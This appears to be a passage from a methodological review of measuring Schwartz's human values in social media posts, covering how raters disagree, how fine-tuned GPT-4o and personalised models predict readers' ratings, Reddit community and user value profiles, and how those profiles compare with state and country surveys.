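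Another 1,079 Americans rated 30 posts each, and half the posts had six or more raters. The raters first practised on four invented posts, correcting any wrong answers. They then took a test on four posts that clearly did or did not express face or self-direction, and needed at least two correct answers to continue. The test was easy to pass, since about two-thirds of people guessing at random would pass if each post amounted to a yes-or-no question.

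Raters used a scale from 0 to 6. To save time, they started with broad groups of values and considered the individual values in a group only if they saw that group in the post. A rater who saw no conservation in a post would skip tradition, security and conformity, so one disagreement about a group could lead to disagreements about several values.

The researchers compared ratings of a post by their rank correlation across the nineteen values, then averaged the results over posts.

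| What they compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given only instructions | .165 |
| Another person | .201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | .260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on posts with high agreement | .294 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, adjusted to the person | .334 |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce the average ratings of 600 posts, which were the ones raters agreed on most among 1,000 posts with more than six raters. The fine-tuned model's ratings matched those of individual readers about as well as the average of eight or more other people's ratings did. An average contains less random error than one person's ratings, and the model had learned to imitate averages, so this result doesn't mean that it understands posts better than people do.

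### Why the correlations look so low

Rank correlation exaggerates disagreement when most ratings are zero. Suppose one reader gives a post 1 for caring, another gives it 1 for tolerance, and each gives 0 for the other 18 values. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their rank correlation is −.06. If both give 0 for every value, the correlation is undefined and the researchers leave the pair out, even though the two agree perfectly.

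Epstein and colleagues therefore call their figures a lower bound on agreement. That claim is slightly too strong, because the correlation is also undefined when only one of the two readers gives all zeros, so some real disagreements are excluded too.

They also report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between two ratings in scale points. On the scale from 0 to 6, individuals were 1.11 points away from the average of a post's other raters, and the fine-tuned model was .76 points away from the consensus. A program that gave every value a zero for every post would do about as well as the fine-tuned model. Its error would equal the average consensus rating, which was roughly .8, judging by the averages reported for each value.

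An all-zero program has no rank correlation with any reader, so the correlations are better evidence that the model detects something. But readers see caring far more often than personal security, so a program that gave every post the same typical profile would also correlate positively with most readers. Comparing the model with such a program would show how much of the .294 correlation depends on the content of the posts.

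### The values that divide readers

The table shows average ratings for eight of the nineteen values, and how far a typical person's ratings and the fine-tuned model's ratings were from the consensus. The first column covers posts that GPT-4o had rated 4 or higher for the value during screening.

| Value | Average rating, posts GPT-4o rated high | Average rating, other posts | Person's error | Model's error |
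|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 2.55 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| Humility | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.62 | .97 |
| Dependability | 1.87 | 1.24 | 1.51 | .92 |
| Hedonism | 2.46 | .96 | 1.33 | .93 |
| Tradition | 1.68 | .68 | 1.17 | .78 |
| Nature | 3.08 | .47 | .74 | .50 |
| Dominance | .47 | .37 | .65 | .57 |
| Personal security | .63 | .21 | .41 | .40 |

The researchers describe humility, caring and dependability as the most subjective values, and personal security, dominance and resources as among the most agreed upon. However, a typical person's error on a value mostly reflects how often readers see that value. Readers rarely see personal security in a post, for example, so they have little to disagree about. Across all nineteen values, the rank correlation between the second column of ratings and a typical person's error is .95.

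The first two columns are better evidence that humility is unusual. Readers gave much higher nature ratings to the posts that GPT-4o had picked for nature. For humility, the two averages were nearly the same, and it was the only value where the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers seem to find a little humility in all kinds of posts, perhaps because many people apply its everyday meaning.

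Some raters explained their answers. In a post warning of a solar storm, one rater saw concern for others in the decision to share the warning. Another thought of the northern lights, which they called "a good reminder of the beauty of earth", and saw humility and nature. In a post where an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher, one rater focused on the gratitude and another on the player's success. Both readings fit the post, and the raters seem to differ mainly in which part of it they noticed.

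For eight of the nineteen values, raters who held the value more strongly tended to rate it higher in posts. The eight were dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. Chance alone would produce about one such result in nineteen tests at the usual 5 per cent level.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. The link could also come partly from people who choose high numbers both in questionnaires and when rating posts. The eight values with this link do not include humility, caring or dependability, so projection does not seem to explain the largest differences. Some ratings were also related to political views. Republicans were more likely to see hedonism, stimulation, humility, nature and both kinds of self-direction.

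### Predicting what one person will see

To adjust predictions to individuals, the researchers needed a short set of questions to measure how a person's readings differ from other people's. They first asked 51 people to rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 combinations of a post and a value. They then subtracted the group's average for each combination from each person's rating to get how far that person differed from the average.

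They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in these differences. The first 25 patterns accounted for 86 per cent of the variation. For each pattern, they wrote a question about the combination of post and value that reflected it most strongly. One question is how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects hedonism, and another is about novelty in the same post. Since 51 people can differ from their average in at most 50 independent ways, needing 25 patterns suggests that readers do not fall into a few simple types.

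All 1,079 raters answered these 25 calibration questions. The researchers then trained a separate random forest for each value. Each forest averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. A tree predicts a person's rating of a post through a series of yes-or-no tests on the fine-tuned model's ratings of the post and the person's calibration answers. For example, a tree might predict a high hedonism rating if the model rated the post as expressing some hedonism and the person saw a lot of it in the holiday plates. The most useful input was usually the model's rating for the value in question.

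The forests raised the average correlation from .294 to .334. Fine-tuning, which learned how people rate in general, had already raised it from .165 to .294, a gain about three times as large. Personalisation may not account for all of the forests' .04 gain, because they also learned from the ratings of 3,000 posts, compared with 600 for fine-tuning. Forests trained without the calibration answers would show how much those answers add.

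The test also used new posts but the same people as the training data. On average, about 17 of each person's 30 posts were in the forests' training data, so a forest could learn a person's habits from their combination of answers. The .334 therefore does not measure how well the method would work for someone who had answered only the 25 questions, which a social media platform would need to know.

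None of the questions concerns humility, because the researchers chose them for the patterns they captured, not to cover every value. The forests therefore predicted how a person sees humility from answers about other values, yet they changed the humility predictions more than any others, by .77 points on average.

### How the task affects agreement

*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), a paper on subjective labelling tasks, distinguishes prescriptive annotation, which tries to make everyone apply one interpretation, from descriptive annotation, which records how interpretations vary. Epstein and colleagues did some of both by teaching raters Schwartz's definitions and then treating their remaining disagreements as legitimate.

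Experts also disagree, and how much they disagree depends on the task. Milkova and Rudnev asked three experts whether Russian posts expressed a given value, one value at a time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, averaged .30 and ranged from .09 for conformity to .53 for hedonism. Three other experts, working on different posts, could assign several values to each post. Their kappa averaged .49, and conformity was again the lowest. The overall kappa of .60 for this second task pools all the values, so it is not comparable to the .30 average. Grouping the ten values into four higher-order values raised the average only from .49 to .56, so confusion between values in the same group explains only part of the disagreement.

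Readers can disagree about a text's main value even when the text was chosen for clarity. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, started with 70,649 Russian texts and selected 1,000 for which two language models had chosen the same main value. Two annotators, given definitions of the ten values, then each picked one value for every text. They agreed on 62 per cent of the texts, with a kappa of .58. At least one of them chose the models' label for 95 per cent, so many of the disagreements probably arose because a text expressed more than one value and the annotators could choose only one.

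### Noise or different perceptions

Researchers have usually treated disagreement between annotators as error. They assume that a post has a correct label and that averaging or a majority vote brings the data closer to it. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works and describe a shift towards treating disagreement as information about how people differ, an approach supporters call perspectivism. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold.

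Averaging ratings from enough people produces stable scores. Demetriou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics*, had a median of 27 Americans rate the values of the speaker in each of 360 songs. The averages had a reliability above .9 for all ten values, so a second group of the same size would produce nearly the same averages. But the average of 27 ratings can reach a reliability of .9 even if a single person's ratings have a reliability of only .25. With six raters, the reliability of the average would be about .67.

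A stable average can also hide disagreement among readers. If five readers give a post 0 for tradition and five give it 6, the average is 3, a rating that nobody chose. Another ten readers might divide in the same way and produce the same average. When Demetriou and colleagues looked at how individual raters ranked the values in each song, they found no reliable agreement on the position of any value in 62 of the 360 songs.

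The most direct way to tell whether readers see different values in a post or just rate inconsistently is to have them rate the same posts again some weeks later. If their second ratings match their first much better than they match other people's, the differences between readers are real. Epstein and colleagues report no such test. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four other language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreement over values probably comes from inconsistent rating too.

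The success of the personalised model does not settle whether readers' differences are real or due to chance. If they were due only to chance, a perfect prediction of the average reading would correlate with one reader's ratings at about the square root of .201, or .45. This limit is probably too high, because the same reasoning gives .33 for the average of five other raters, and the researchers found only .260. Still, a better model of the average reader might reach .334 without using any information about individuals. The links with people's own values and politics are more direct evidence that some differences are real.

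Both explanations can be true at once, and some methods try to separate them. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a statistical model in which each group of annotators has its own correct label for an item, and each annotator sometimes answers carelessly. The model can separate the two because careless answers are scattered, while real differences recur among a group's members. In simulations where a minority made up a fifth of the annotators and the groups often disagreed, the model recovered the minority's labels much better than majority voting did.

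However, it overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed, and researchers have to specify which groups to compare, which is not obvious for values in posts. Epstein's raters differed by party on several values but by age on only one, and the calibration questions showed no sign of a few distinct types of rater.

### What this means for labels and community scores

If disagreement is mostly noise, the remedy is more annotators per post. Three are too few for a divisive post. If 60 per cent of readers would see tradition in a post, two separate panels of three would reach opposite majority verdicts 46 per cent of the time, and a classifier could be scored as wrong for matching one panel and not the other. If the differences are real, more annotators will make the majority label stable, but it will still misrepresent the other 40 per cent. Recording the share of readers who see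 the value works in both cases. A single label loses little information for nature, because readers largely agree on which posts express it, but it is hard to defend for humility.

A community's value score has the same problem, because it reflects the perceptions of the people who labelled the training data. In the Reddit study by Borenstein and colleagues, annotators ranked sets of three sentences by how strongly they expressed a value. The instructions, reproduced in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, include the warning that "in many cases, there is no single correct answer". The resulting scores describe how readers like the annotators see a forum's writing, and its members may read it differently. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators.

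Averaging ratings does not remove biases that all the annotators share, though some of these biases do little harm to comparisons. If the annotators see too much humility everywhere, every forum's humility score rises, but their ranking may not change. If they take one forum's ironic jokes about obedience at face value, however, that forum's conformity score will be wrong. Researchers need members to rate a sample of the posts if they want to know how members understand one another, and outsiders if they want to know how the forum looks to the public.

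## Value profiles of Reddit communities and users

Researchers can build a value profile of an online community or one of its members by averaging a classifier's output over many posts. Two projects have done this on Reddit, a site made up of forums called subreddits. The community profiles often differ between subreddits in ways that make sense, but they depend heavily on what a subreddit discusses and how cheerfully its members write. The user profiles rarely predicted who would disagree with whom.

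### From nine million posts to 11,616 profiles

In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein and colleagues collected posts and comments written between January and August 2022. They kept those with at least ten words and at least ten upvotes, the votes readers give to posts they like. They left out adult forums, non-English text, and any forum with fewer than 5,000 subscribers or 250 usable posts, and took a random 1,000 posts from the larger forums. This gave them about nine million posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits. Half of the posts had 26 words or fewer. (An early abstract gives the total as six million, but the 2025 conference version has nine.)

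They then fine-tuned two DeBERTa classifiers. They trained the relevance model on ValueNet's everyday scenarios and the arguments in Webis-ArgValues-22. It takes the name of a value and a text, and returns the probability that the text concerns the value. They trained the stance model only on the ValueNet scenarios that are for or against a value. It returns a number from −1 (against the value) to 1 (for it). For each post, they ran the relevance model once for each of the ten values, and the stance model only for values with a probability above .5.

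A community's two scores for a value are averages over its posts:

relevance = sum of p over all posts ÷ number of posts

stance = sum of s over posts with p above .5 ÷ number of posts with p above .5

Here p is a post's probability of concerning the value, and s is its stance. Suppose a forum has only four posts, with these results for tradition:

| Post | p | s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .90 | −.80 |
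| 2 | .70 | +.20 |
| 3 | .40 | none |
| 4 | .00 | none |

The forum's relevance score is 2.0 ÷ 4 = .50, and its stance score is −.60 ÷ 2 = −.30. A forum in which every post had a probability of exactly .50 would get the same relevance score but no stance score, because none of its posts would pass the cut-off. A stance near zero can mean that members are lukewarm about a value or evenly split over it. The stance score may also be based on very few posts. If only 1 per cent of a forum's 1,000 posts pass the cut-off for tradition, its stance score for tradition is the average of just ten posts.

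### How accurate the models are on Reddit

On held-out text from the two training datasets, the relevance model reached an F1 of .76. That figure is probably on a different scale from the scores of around .33 for nineteen values in news sentences. Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023), in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, trained similar models on the same data. Their F1 seems to average the scores for "relevant" and "not relevant", since a program that labels everything relevant gets an average recall of exactly .50. Borenstein and colleagues describe their result as similar to these figures, so it was probably averaged the same way.

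Van der Meer and colleagues also tested models on a dataset they had not been trained on. A model trained on arguments scored .76 on other arguments but .46 on ValueNet's scenarios, where flagging everything scores .40. A model trained on the scenarios scored .66 on other scenarios and .57 on arguments. *MoralBERT* (2024), a study of classifiers for a different set of moral values, also found that they did notably better on the kind of text they were trained on. An F1 of .76 on scenarios and arguments is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on Reddit.

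Borenstein and colleagues tested both models on Reddit posts. Most posts express no value, so a random sample would have given them few examples to label. To test the relevance model, they instead assembled sets of three posts based on the model's estimate of the probability that each post concerned a particular value: one above .8, one between .4 and .6, and one below .2. Three of the researchers ranked the posts in each set by how strongly they expressed the value. They ranked five sets per value, or 50 in all.

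The annotators' rankings correlated with one another at .63 on average, and the model's ranking correlated with their combined ranking at .51. In a ranking of three posts, swapping two adjacent posts lowers the correlation from 1 to .5, so the model's average was about what one such swap would produce. With only 50 sets, the model's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about .35 to .70. The model did better at picking the most relevant post, scoring .87 out of 1 for the relevance of its first choice, though picking at random would also score well above zero.

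For the stance model, two annotators labelled 200 posts that the relevance model had flagged with high confidence as positive, negative, or neutral/unrelated. Their kappa was .47 overall, but it ranged from .77 for hedonism and stimulation to .26 for universalism and −.27 for self-direction, which is worse than chance. The figures for individual values are rough because each is based on 20 posts. The annotators then resolved their disagreements through discussion. On the posts they agreed were positive or negative, the stance model reached an F1 of .72.

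Checking only the posts that a relevance model confidently flags does not show how many relevant posts it missed. For example, a model might give 500 of 10,000 posts a probability above .8 for tradition, and the other 9,500 a probability below .2. If readers find tradition in 80 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, the model has found 400 tradition posts and missed 285, or about four in ten of the total. If it mostly misses affectionate posts about family customs, the forum's stance on tradition will look more hostile than it is, and collecting more posts will not correct the error.

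The test also leaves out the relevance model's mistakes. The stance model has no neutral option, so in use it assigns a stance even to posts that have nothing to do with the value. For example, the relevance model assigned a high probability that a question about favourite songs to perform live concerned power. Posts with probabilities just above .5 probably include more such mistakes, and they count as much towards a forum's stance as those with high probabilities. A better test would label random posts from every probability band and weight the results by how many posts each band contains.

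Newer models might make fewer of these errors. *MoVa* (2025), a benchmark of 16 datasets on morals and values, found that prompting a language model to assign all labels at once matched or beat fine-tuned classifiers on human values. Rescoring the same Reddit posts this way would show which findings depend on the 2022-era training data.

### Forums that discuss a value and forums that favour it

Many of the forums with the highest relevance scores are unsurprising, such as r/resumes for achievement, r/Adoption for benevolence and r/climatechange for universalism. Borenstein and colleagues also measured how much each forum expresses values overall, by taking the square root of the sum of its ten squared relevance scores. Debating forums such as r/changemyview scored near the top, and forums for identifying fish or growing crystals scored near the bottom.

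The stance scores show whether a forum that discusses a value supports or opposes it. r/atheism, for example, is among the thirty forums where tradition is most relevant, but its stance towards tradition is negative.

However, r/religion and r/monarchism also have a negative stance towards tradition. In r/religion, the reason may be that people of different faiths criticise one another's customs, but it is less plausible that monarchists dislike tradition. The annotation instructions may explain the result. Stance annotators were told to mark a sentence as negative if it opposes a value or describes a situation where "the value is disregarded or broken". A monarchist lamenting the abolition of a royal house would then count as negative towards tradition. This definition combines the writer's stance with whether the value is being upheld. The 2024 Touché annotators recorded the latter as attained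 or constrained.

The same ambiguity affects the best-known finding, that r/vegan has a very negative stance towards conformity. Borenstein and colleagues plausibly interpret this as vegans challenging the status quo, but Schwartz's definition of conformity also includes restraint from actions that harm others. A post condemning a slaughterhouse describes a lack of restraint, so it could count as negative even though its author wants more restraint. The stance model does label posts this way. It marked a sentence about a police report of a man beating his girlfriend as negative towards conformity, although the writer was evidently not defending him.

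The researchers compare universalism in r/vegan and r/carnivore, citing a review that found it more important to vegetarians than to meat-eaters. Universalism is slightly more relevant in r/vegan, as the review would suggest, but r/carnivore has a more favourable stance towards it. They count this result as similar to the review's. They also found that r/GenX is more favourable to achievement than r/Millennials, which contradicts an earlier survey. These comparisons are a weak test of the method because, without a prediction fixed in advance, researchers can treat agreement with earlier work as validation and disagreement as a discovery. Their comparisons with state and country surveys are a stricter test.

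### Topic and tone

If the profiles measure something about communities, similar communities should have similar profiles. To check this, Borenstein and colleagues combined each forum's ten relevance and ten stance scores into a list of twenty numbers and compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and decreases as their patterns diverge. They matched each forum with the one whose public description was closest in meaning, and separately with the one that shared the largest proportion of its users. Both kinds of match had an average similarity of .81, compared with .64 for random pairs.

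With more than 11,000 forums, this difference is far too large to be chance. But it would also appear if the profiles recorded only topics. Two forums with similar descriptions usually discuss the same things, and people who use both probably do so because the forums share a subject. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish similar values from similar topics.

The lists of top forums suggest that relevance scores, at least, reflect a forum's topic. All thirty top forums for tradition are about religion or its rejection, and none is about, say, folk music or regional cooking. Most of the top forums for security are about war or defence, and ten of the thirty are named after Ukraine or the war there, which Russia escalated into a full-scale invasion in February 2022, during the collection period. A forum about home alarms or job security might matter just as much to people who value safety.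 The relevance model hardly separates the neighbouring values of hedonism and stimulation, which share 25 of their top thirty forums. In many of these shared forums, people post selfies, outfits or cakes.

How strongly a forum expresses values depends a lot on the kind of conversation it hosts, as two vegan forums show. r/DebateAVegan is among the twenty forums that express values most strongly overall, while r/vegan1200isplenty, where people share low-calorie vegan meals, is among the twenty that express them least. Someone who is vegan for the sake of animals could belong to both, but her posts would express values strongly only in the debate forum.

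Because relevance scores are not centred, debating forums tend to score high on several values at once. They fill much of the top thirty for both self-direction and universalism. Centring the scores would make it easier to see which values stand out within each forum.

Stance should do more to separate values from topic, because forums on opposite sides of an issue share a topic. The forums with the closest overall profiles show how far it succeeds:

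| Forum | Some of its ten closest forums by value profile |
|---|---|
| r/Feminism | r/prochoice, r/prolife, r/antiwoke |
| r/Capitalism | r/Unions, r/labor, r/BernieSanders |
| r/atheism | r/exmuslim, r/Judaism, r/progressive_islam |
| r/vegan | r/transgenderUK, r/DeepThoughts, r/exvegans |

r/prochoice and r/prolife are both among the forums closest to r/Feminism, even though the comparison includes stance. They argue about the same subject from opposite sides. r/Feminism and r/MensRights are also both strongly negative towards conformity, and both score high on the relevance of universalism, benevolence and self-direction. These results fit a profile that mostly records topic. The r/vegan row fits less well, because its neighbours have little in common as topics, and r/vegan differs clearly from r/carnivore on conformity. So the profiles contain something besides topic, but it need not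 be values.

Tone is one possible explanation. Cryptocurrency forums are among the ten most favourable forums for nine of the ten values, and r/AllCryptoBets alone is on the lists for power, stimulation, benevolence and universalism. People promoting coins probably write enthusiastically about everything, and the stance model scores that enthusiasm as support for whichever value is being measured. They are unlikely to be unusually devoted to the welfare of humanity and nature. Conversely, r/depression is among the forums most hostile to hedonism and stimulation, and r/CrimeInTheD is among the most hostile to benevolence, universalism and security.

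Some results also come from words with more than one meaning. Half of the ten forums most favourable to security are about programming, computer science or cryptography, including r/rust and r/haskell. Their members presumably discuss safe code and secure systems.

Researchers could measure the general sentiment of each forum's posts and test whether differences in stance remain after controlling for it. To separate topic from values, they could compare posts by the same people in different forums. If a profile reflects what people care about, users who write a lot about tradition in a political forum should also write about it more than other users do in a cooking forum. Neither Reddit project reports such a comparison.

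### What ten upvotes leave out

Borenstein and colleagues removed posts with fewer than ten upvotes to reduce noise from low-quality text. Because upvotes reflect readers' approval, the resulting profile describes what a community rewards more than what its members write. This is an advantage for some questions, since a hostile visitor's unpopular post is little evidence of a forum's values.

Keeping only posts with at least ten upvotes can also make communities look more unanimous than they are. Suppose 70 of a forum's 100 posts express the majority view and 30 dissent. If 40 per cent of the majority's posts reach ten upvotes but only 10 per cent of the dissenting ones do, 28 majority posts and 3 dissenting ones remain. Dissent falls from 30 per cent of the forum to about 10 per cent of the sample, which inflates the measured differences between opposed forums.

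A fixed threshold is also harder to reach in small forums. Ten upvotes may be rare in a forum with 5,000 subscribers and routine in one with millions, so the filter compares the most popular posts from small forums with fairly ordinary posts from large ones. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Internet’s Hidden Values*, avoided this by defining high-scoring comments as those above the 95th percentile in their own forum.

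Their results suggest which posts such filters favour. They had GPT-4o name up to three qualities that might explain the popularity of each of 16,000 high-scoring comments from 80 subreddits. It gave "relatable" for 48 per cent of the comments and "humor" for 42 per cent. Popular comments therefore contain a lot of humour, and a classifier trained on serious arguments is most likely to make mistakes on humour. They did not label low-scoring comments in the same way, so these figures don't show that jokes earn more upvotes.

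Goyal and colleagues compared high-scoring and low-scoring comments on how supportive, agreeable and polite they were. In about four-fifths of the forums with a statistically significant result, comments with these qualities were less likely to score high. If the same is true at the ten-upvote cutoff, the filter removes some of the kind comments in these forums and their benevolence scores are too low. Recomputing the profiles without the filter, or with a percentile cutoff for each forum, would show how much the filter changes them.

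### Whether people with different profiles disagree

Van der Meer and colleagues built profiles of individual users to test the prediction that two people who disagree online have less similar values than two people who agree. They started with Debagreement, a dataset of comments and replies from five subreddits about Brexit, climate change, Black Lives Matter (BLM), the Democrats and the Republicans. At least three crowdworkers had labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

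The researchers then collected up to 1,000 recent comments by each author, from any subreddit. After removing adult, gaming and picture forums, they had 11.4 million comments from about 19,000 users. A BERT classifier decided which of the ten values each comment concerned, and a user's score for a value was its share of all that user's value mentions:

score = comments concerning the value ÷ total value mentions across all ten values

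They compared profiles in four ways. One was Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs of values that two users rank in opposite orders. Ten values form 45 pairs, so:

similarity = 1 − 2 × pairs in opposite orders ÷ 45

Two users who rank 15 of the 45 pairs differently have a similarity of .33, which is about the average in these forums.

For each comparison, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if disagreeing pairs have less similar profiles than if there is no difference. They treated a factor above 3 as evidence for a difference, one below one-third as evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive. They ran 100 tests, one for each combination of the five subreddits, four similarity measures, and five minimum numbers of value-related comments per user.

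Most of the tests favoured no difference. In the clearest case, from the Brexit forum, the data were about thirteen times as likely if value profiles were unrelated to disagreement as if they were related. Six tests favoured the predicted difference, with Bayes factors between 3.2 and 17.5. Five of these came from the BLM forum and one from the Brexit forum, where few users remained after the strictest filter. The five BLM tests used much the same users with different settings, so their results are closer to one finding than to five. Bayes factors also do not measure how large a difference is.

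Van der Meer and colleagues suggest that a link appeared in the BLM forum because its users had the most diverse value profiles. But their formula measures similarity, and the average they report was highest in that forum, at .34, compared with .26 to .32 elsewhere. Unless the reported figure is actually a distance, BLM users had the least diverse profiles, and the explanation fails.

Values may still matter to disagreement despite the mostly negative results, because the classifier detected only whether a value was relevant to a text. Political opponents who write about the same subjects would therefore often have similar profiles. Borenstein and colleagues added their stance model partly to correct this, but they did not repeat the test of disagreement.

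Van der Meer and colleagues also read pairs that did not fit the prediction. Some users had written too little about values, and some replies only answered a factual question. In other pairs, the users shared a goal but disagreed about whether a decision would serve it, or disputed only part of a comment. Even perfect profiles would not predict these kinds of disagreement.

The classifier may also have been inaccurate. Stimulation was the most frequent value in three of the five groups of users, including both the Democratic and the Republican groups. Political argument can be exciting, but love of novelty is an unlikely main value for people who frequent political forums. The classifier may have labeled any lively or emotional language as stimulation.

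The researchers also tested whether value profiles help a program predict agreement from the text of a comment and its reply. Adding the two users' profiles raised F1 from .62 to .64. Without the text, the program reached an F1 of .31 using value profiles and .41 using a summary of the users' ordinary vocabulary. The value profile therefore misses most of what a person's writing reveals about whether they will agree, though some of what it misses is probably just which subjects and political groups they write about.

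### Questionnaires in place of estimated profiles

In a second experiment, van der Meer and colleagues took one profile in each pair from a questionnaire instead. They recruited 26 people online, who filled in the 21-portrait questionnaire and then said whether they agreed with comments from the five subreddits. After dropping three comments that mostly received neutral or uncertain answers, they had 22 comments and 572 judgements. They compared each participant's questionnaire profile with the estimated profile of each comment's author to see whether people disagreed more with authors whose values differed from their own.

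Most results moved from favouring no difference to being inconclusive. Two results favoured the prediction, with Bayes factors of 6.5 and 3.1, both from the Democrats forum, where the first experiment had found nothing. The researchers note that questionnaires remove some of the noise in estimated profiles, and conclude that estimated profiles need careful checking against self-reports.

The shift toward inconclusive results could simply be due to the smaller amount of data. With little data, a Bayes factor tends to stay near 1 whether or not there is a difference, and 26 people judging 22 comments provide far less data than thousands of pairs of Reddit users. The experiment therefore does not show that better profiles would have revealed a link. It also tested something slightly different, because the participants were outsiders judging a stranger's comment, whereas the Reddit users were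 replying to each other.

The questionnaire scores were noisy too. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .72 for conformity to .05 for tradition, although with so few people these estimates are very uncertain. At a reliability of .05, even a perfect measure of how much people value tradition could correlate with their tradition scores at only about .22.

The researchers may also have made an error in preparing these scores. They describe centring each person's ratings and then dividing the profile by the sum of all scores. If they mean the centred scores, the sum will be close to zero, because the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Dividing by a sum of −.2, for example, would turn a score of +1.0 into −5.0 and reverse the order of the person's values. Dividing by the sum of the original ratings would avoid this.

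The researchers had no Reddit posts from the 26 participants, so the experiment did not compare participants' questionnaires with profiles estimated from their own posts. The researchers call for data that would allow this comparison. Until such data exist for classifiers of this kind, the closest evidence comes from the word-count studies, which found a weak match between people's writing and their questionnaires.

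## Checking online text against surveys of populations and of community members

Averages over many people can be accurate even when estimates for individuals are poor, so a method that fails to profile single Reddit users might still describe a state or a country. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein and colleagues tested this for both American states and countries. Users of forums for American states discussed tradition more in states where pollsters find more conservatives and more religious people. But across 32 countries, the Reddit scores had no relation to people's answers on Schwartz's questionnaire.

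### Fifty states and thirty-two countries

For the first test, the researchers ranked the 50 US states by their classifier's relevance score for tradition in the states' Reddit forums. They compared this ranking with two 2014 Pew Research Center surveys of how conservative and how religious each state's residents are. The rank correlation was .55 for conservatism and .63 for religiosity. These correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are imprecise because there are only 50 states. The true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about .3 to .7 for conservatism and .4 to .8 for religiosity.

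The simplest explanation for the match is that people in religious states write more about religion. A state forum full of complaints about churches and liquor laws would score as high on relevance as one full of invitations to church events. Neither Pew survey measured tradition as Schwartz defines it, and the researchers report no state results for the other nine values.

The topics people discuss are still evidence about the place where they live. *American cultural regions mapped through the lexical analysis of social media* (2022), a study of 3.3 billion geotagged tweets, assumes that cultural differences show up in people's choice of topics. If so, church matters in a state whose residents often discuss it, whether they speak for or against it. The relevance score can indicate this, but not how highly residents rate tradition.

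The second test compared the values expressed on Reddit with the questionnaire scores that Schwartz and Cieciuch collected from 49 cultural groups. Borenstein and colleagues searched for forums that residents of each country use, leaving out those mainly for tourists, and found at least one for 41 countries. They kept posts in the language they thought residents were most likely to use online, and sampled up to 2,000 posts and 2,000 comments per country. They then dropped countries with fewer than 250 items, which left 32. They translated the text into English with Google Translate, scored it, and correlated the countries' Reddit and questionnaire scores separately for each value.

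| Value | Rank correlation across 32 countries |
|---|---|
| Tradition | .22 |
| Stimulation | .16 |
| Security | .10 |
| Hedonism | .04 |
| Universalism | .01 |
| Conformity | −.04 |
| Self-direction | −.12 |
| Achievement | −.16 |
| Power | −.21 |
| Benevolence | −.31 |
| Average | −.03 |

With 32 countries, a correlation has to reach about .35 to be statistically significant, and none of the ten does. They vary about as much as they would by chance if every true correlation were zero, so chance could explain the negative result for benevolence. Tradition has the highest correlation, and its true value could be as high as about .5, so the two tests conflict less than they seem to.

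### Why the country scores might not match

The small number of countries makes each correlation uncertain, but it explains their average less well. If the ten results were independent, chance would rarely move their average by more than about .11. The real margin is probably wider because a country's scores on different values are related. Even so, a true average of .30 would be hard to miss.

Some countries also contributed very little text. If 5 per cent of posts concern tradition, a sample of 250 posts would contain about 12 of them, but chance could make the number as low as 6 or as high as 19. Splitting each country's posts into two random halves and correlating the two sets of scores across countries would show how much of the ranking is due to chance.

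Another likely cause is the use of relevance without stance. The ten scores for each country appear to be relevance scores, and people often write about a value because someone has violated it. The forums where conformity is most relevant include r/policebrutality, r/BadNeighbors and r/legaladvice, and those for benevolence include r/emotionalabuse, r/survivinginfidelity and r/regretfulparents. A country's forum could therefore score high on benevolence because its members care about their families or because they are describing family troubles, but only the first would raise questionnaire scores.

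Current events have a similar effect. Ukrainians answered the questionnaire before the invasion, but the posts date from January to August 2022, when they were writing about it. Their forums would have scored high on security however much Ukrainians usually value it.

Translation adds errors that differ between languages. Borenstein and colleagues checked a sample of the translations and found them satisfactory, but a readable translation can still lose irony or religious overtones. Posts from Australia and New Zealand needed no translation, so any general effect of translation would make English-speaking countries look different from the rest. Researchers could measure this error by having people label posts in the original language and comparing those labels with the classifier's output on the translations.

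The questionnaire scores are also an imperfect standard. Most samples were convenience samples, so a country's rank might partly reflect whether the local team recruited students or parents. The questionnaire did not reach the level of measurement invariance needed to compare group averages.

Random error of this kind weakens a correlation without removing it. If half the variation in each set of country scores were error, a true correlation of .60 would appear as .30:

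.60 × √(.50 × .50) = .30

Error could reduce the correlation to almost nothing only if it made up nearly all of at least one set of scores. Survey error probably contributed to the result but is unlikely to explain it alone.

### Who writes online text

Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users differ from the people who answered the questionnaires. In a survey of 5,022 American adults by Pew Research Center (2025), 26 per cent said they used Reddit and 21 per cent X, as reported in Mobile Marketing Reads' *YouTube and Facebook remain dominant*. According to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), 61 per cent of Reddit users are male and 44 per cent are aged 18 to 29. The highest concentrations of users are in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

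A small share of these users write most of the text. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) examined comments by about ten million Reddit users a month. The most active fifth wrote 84 per cent of the comments, and about half of all users commented only once in the month.

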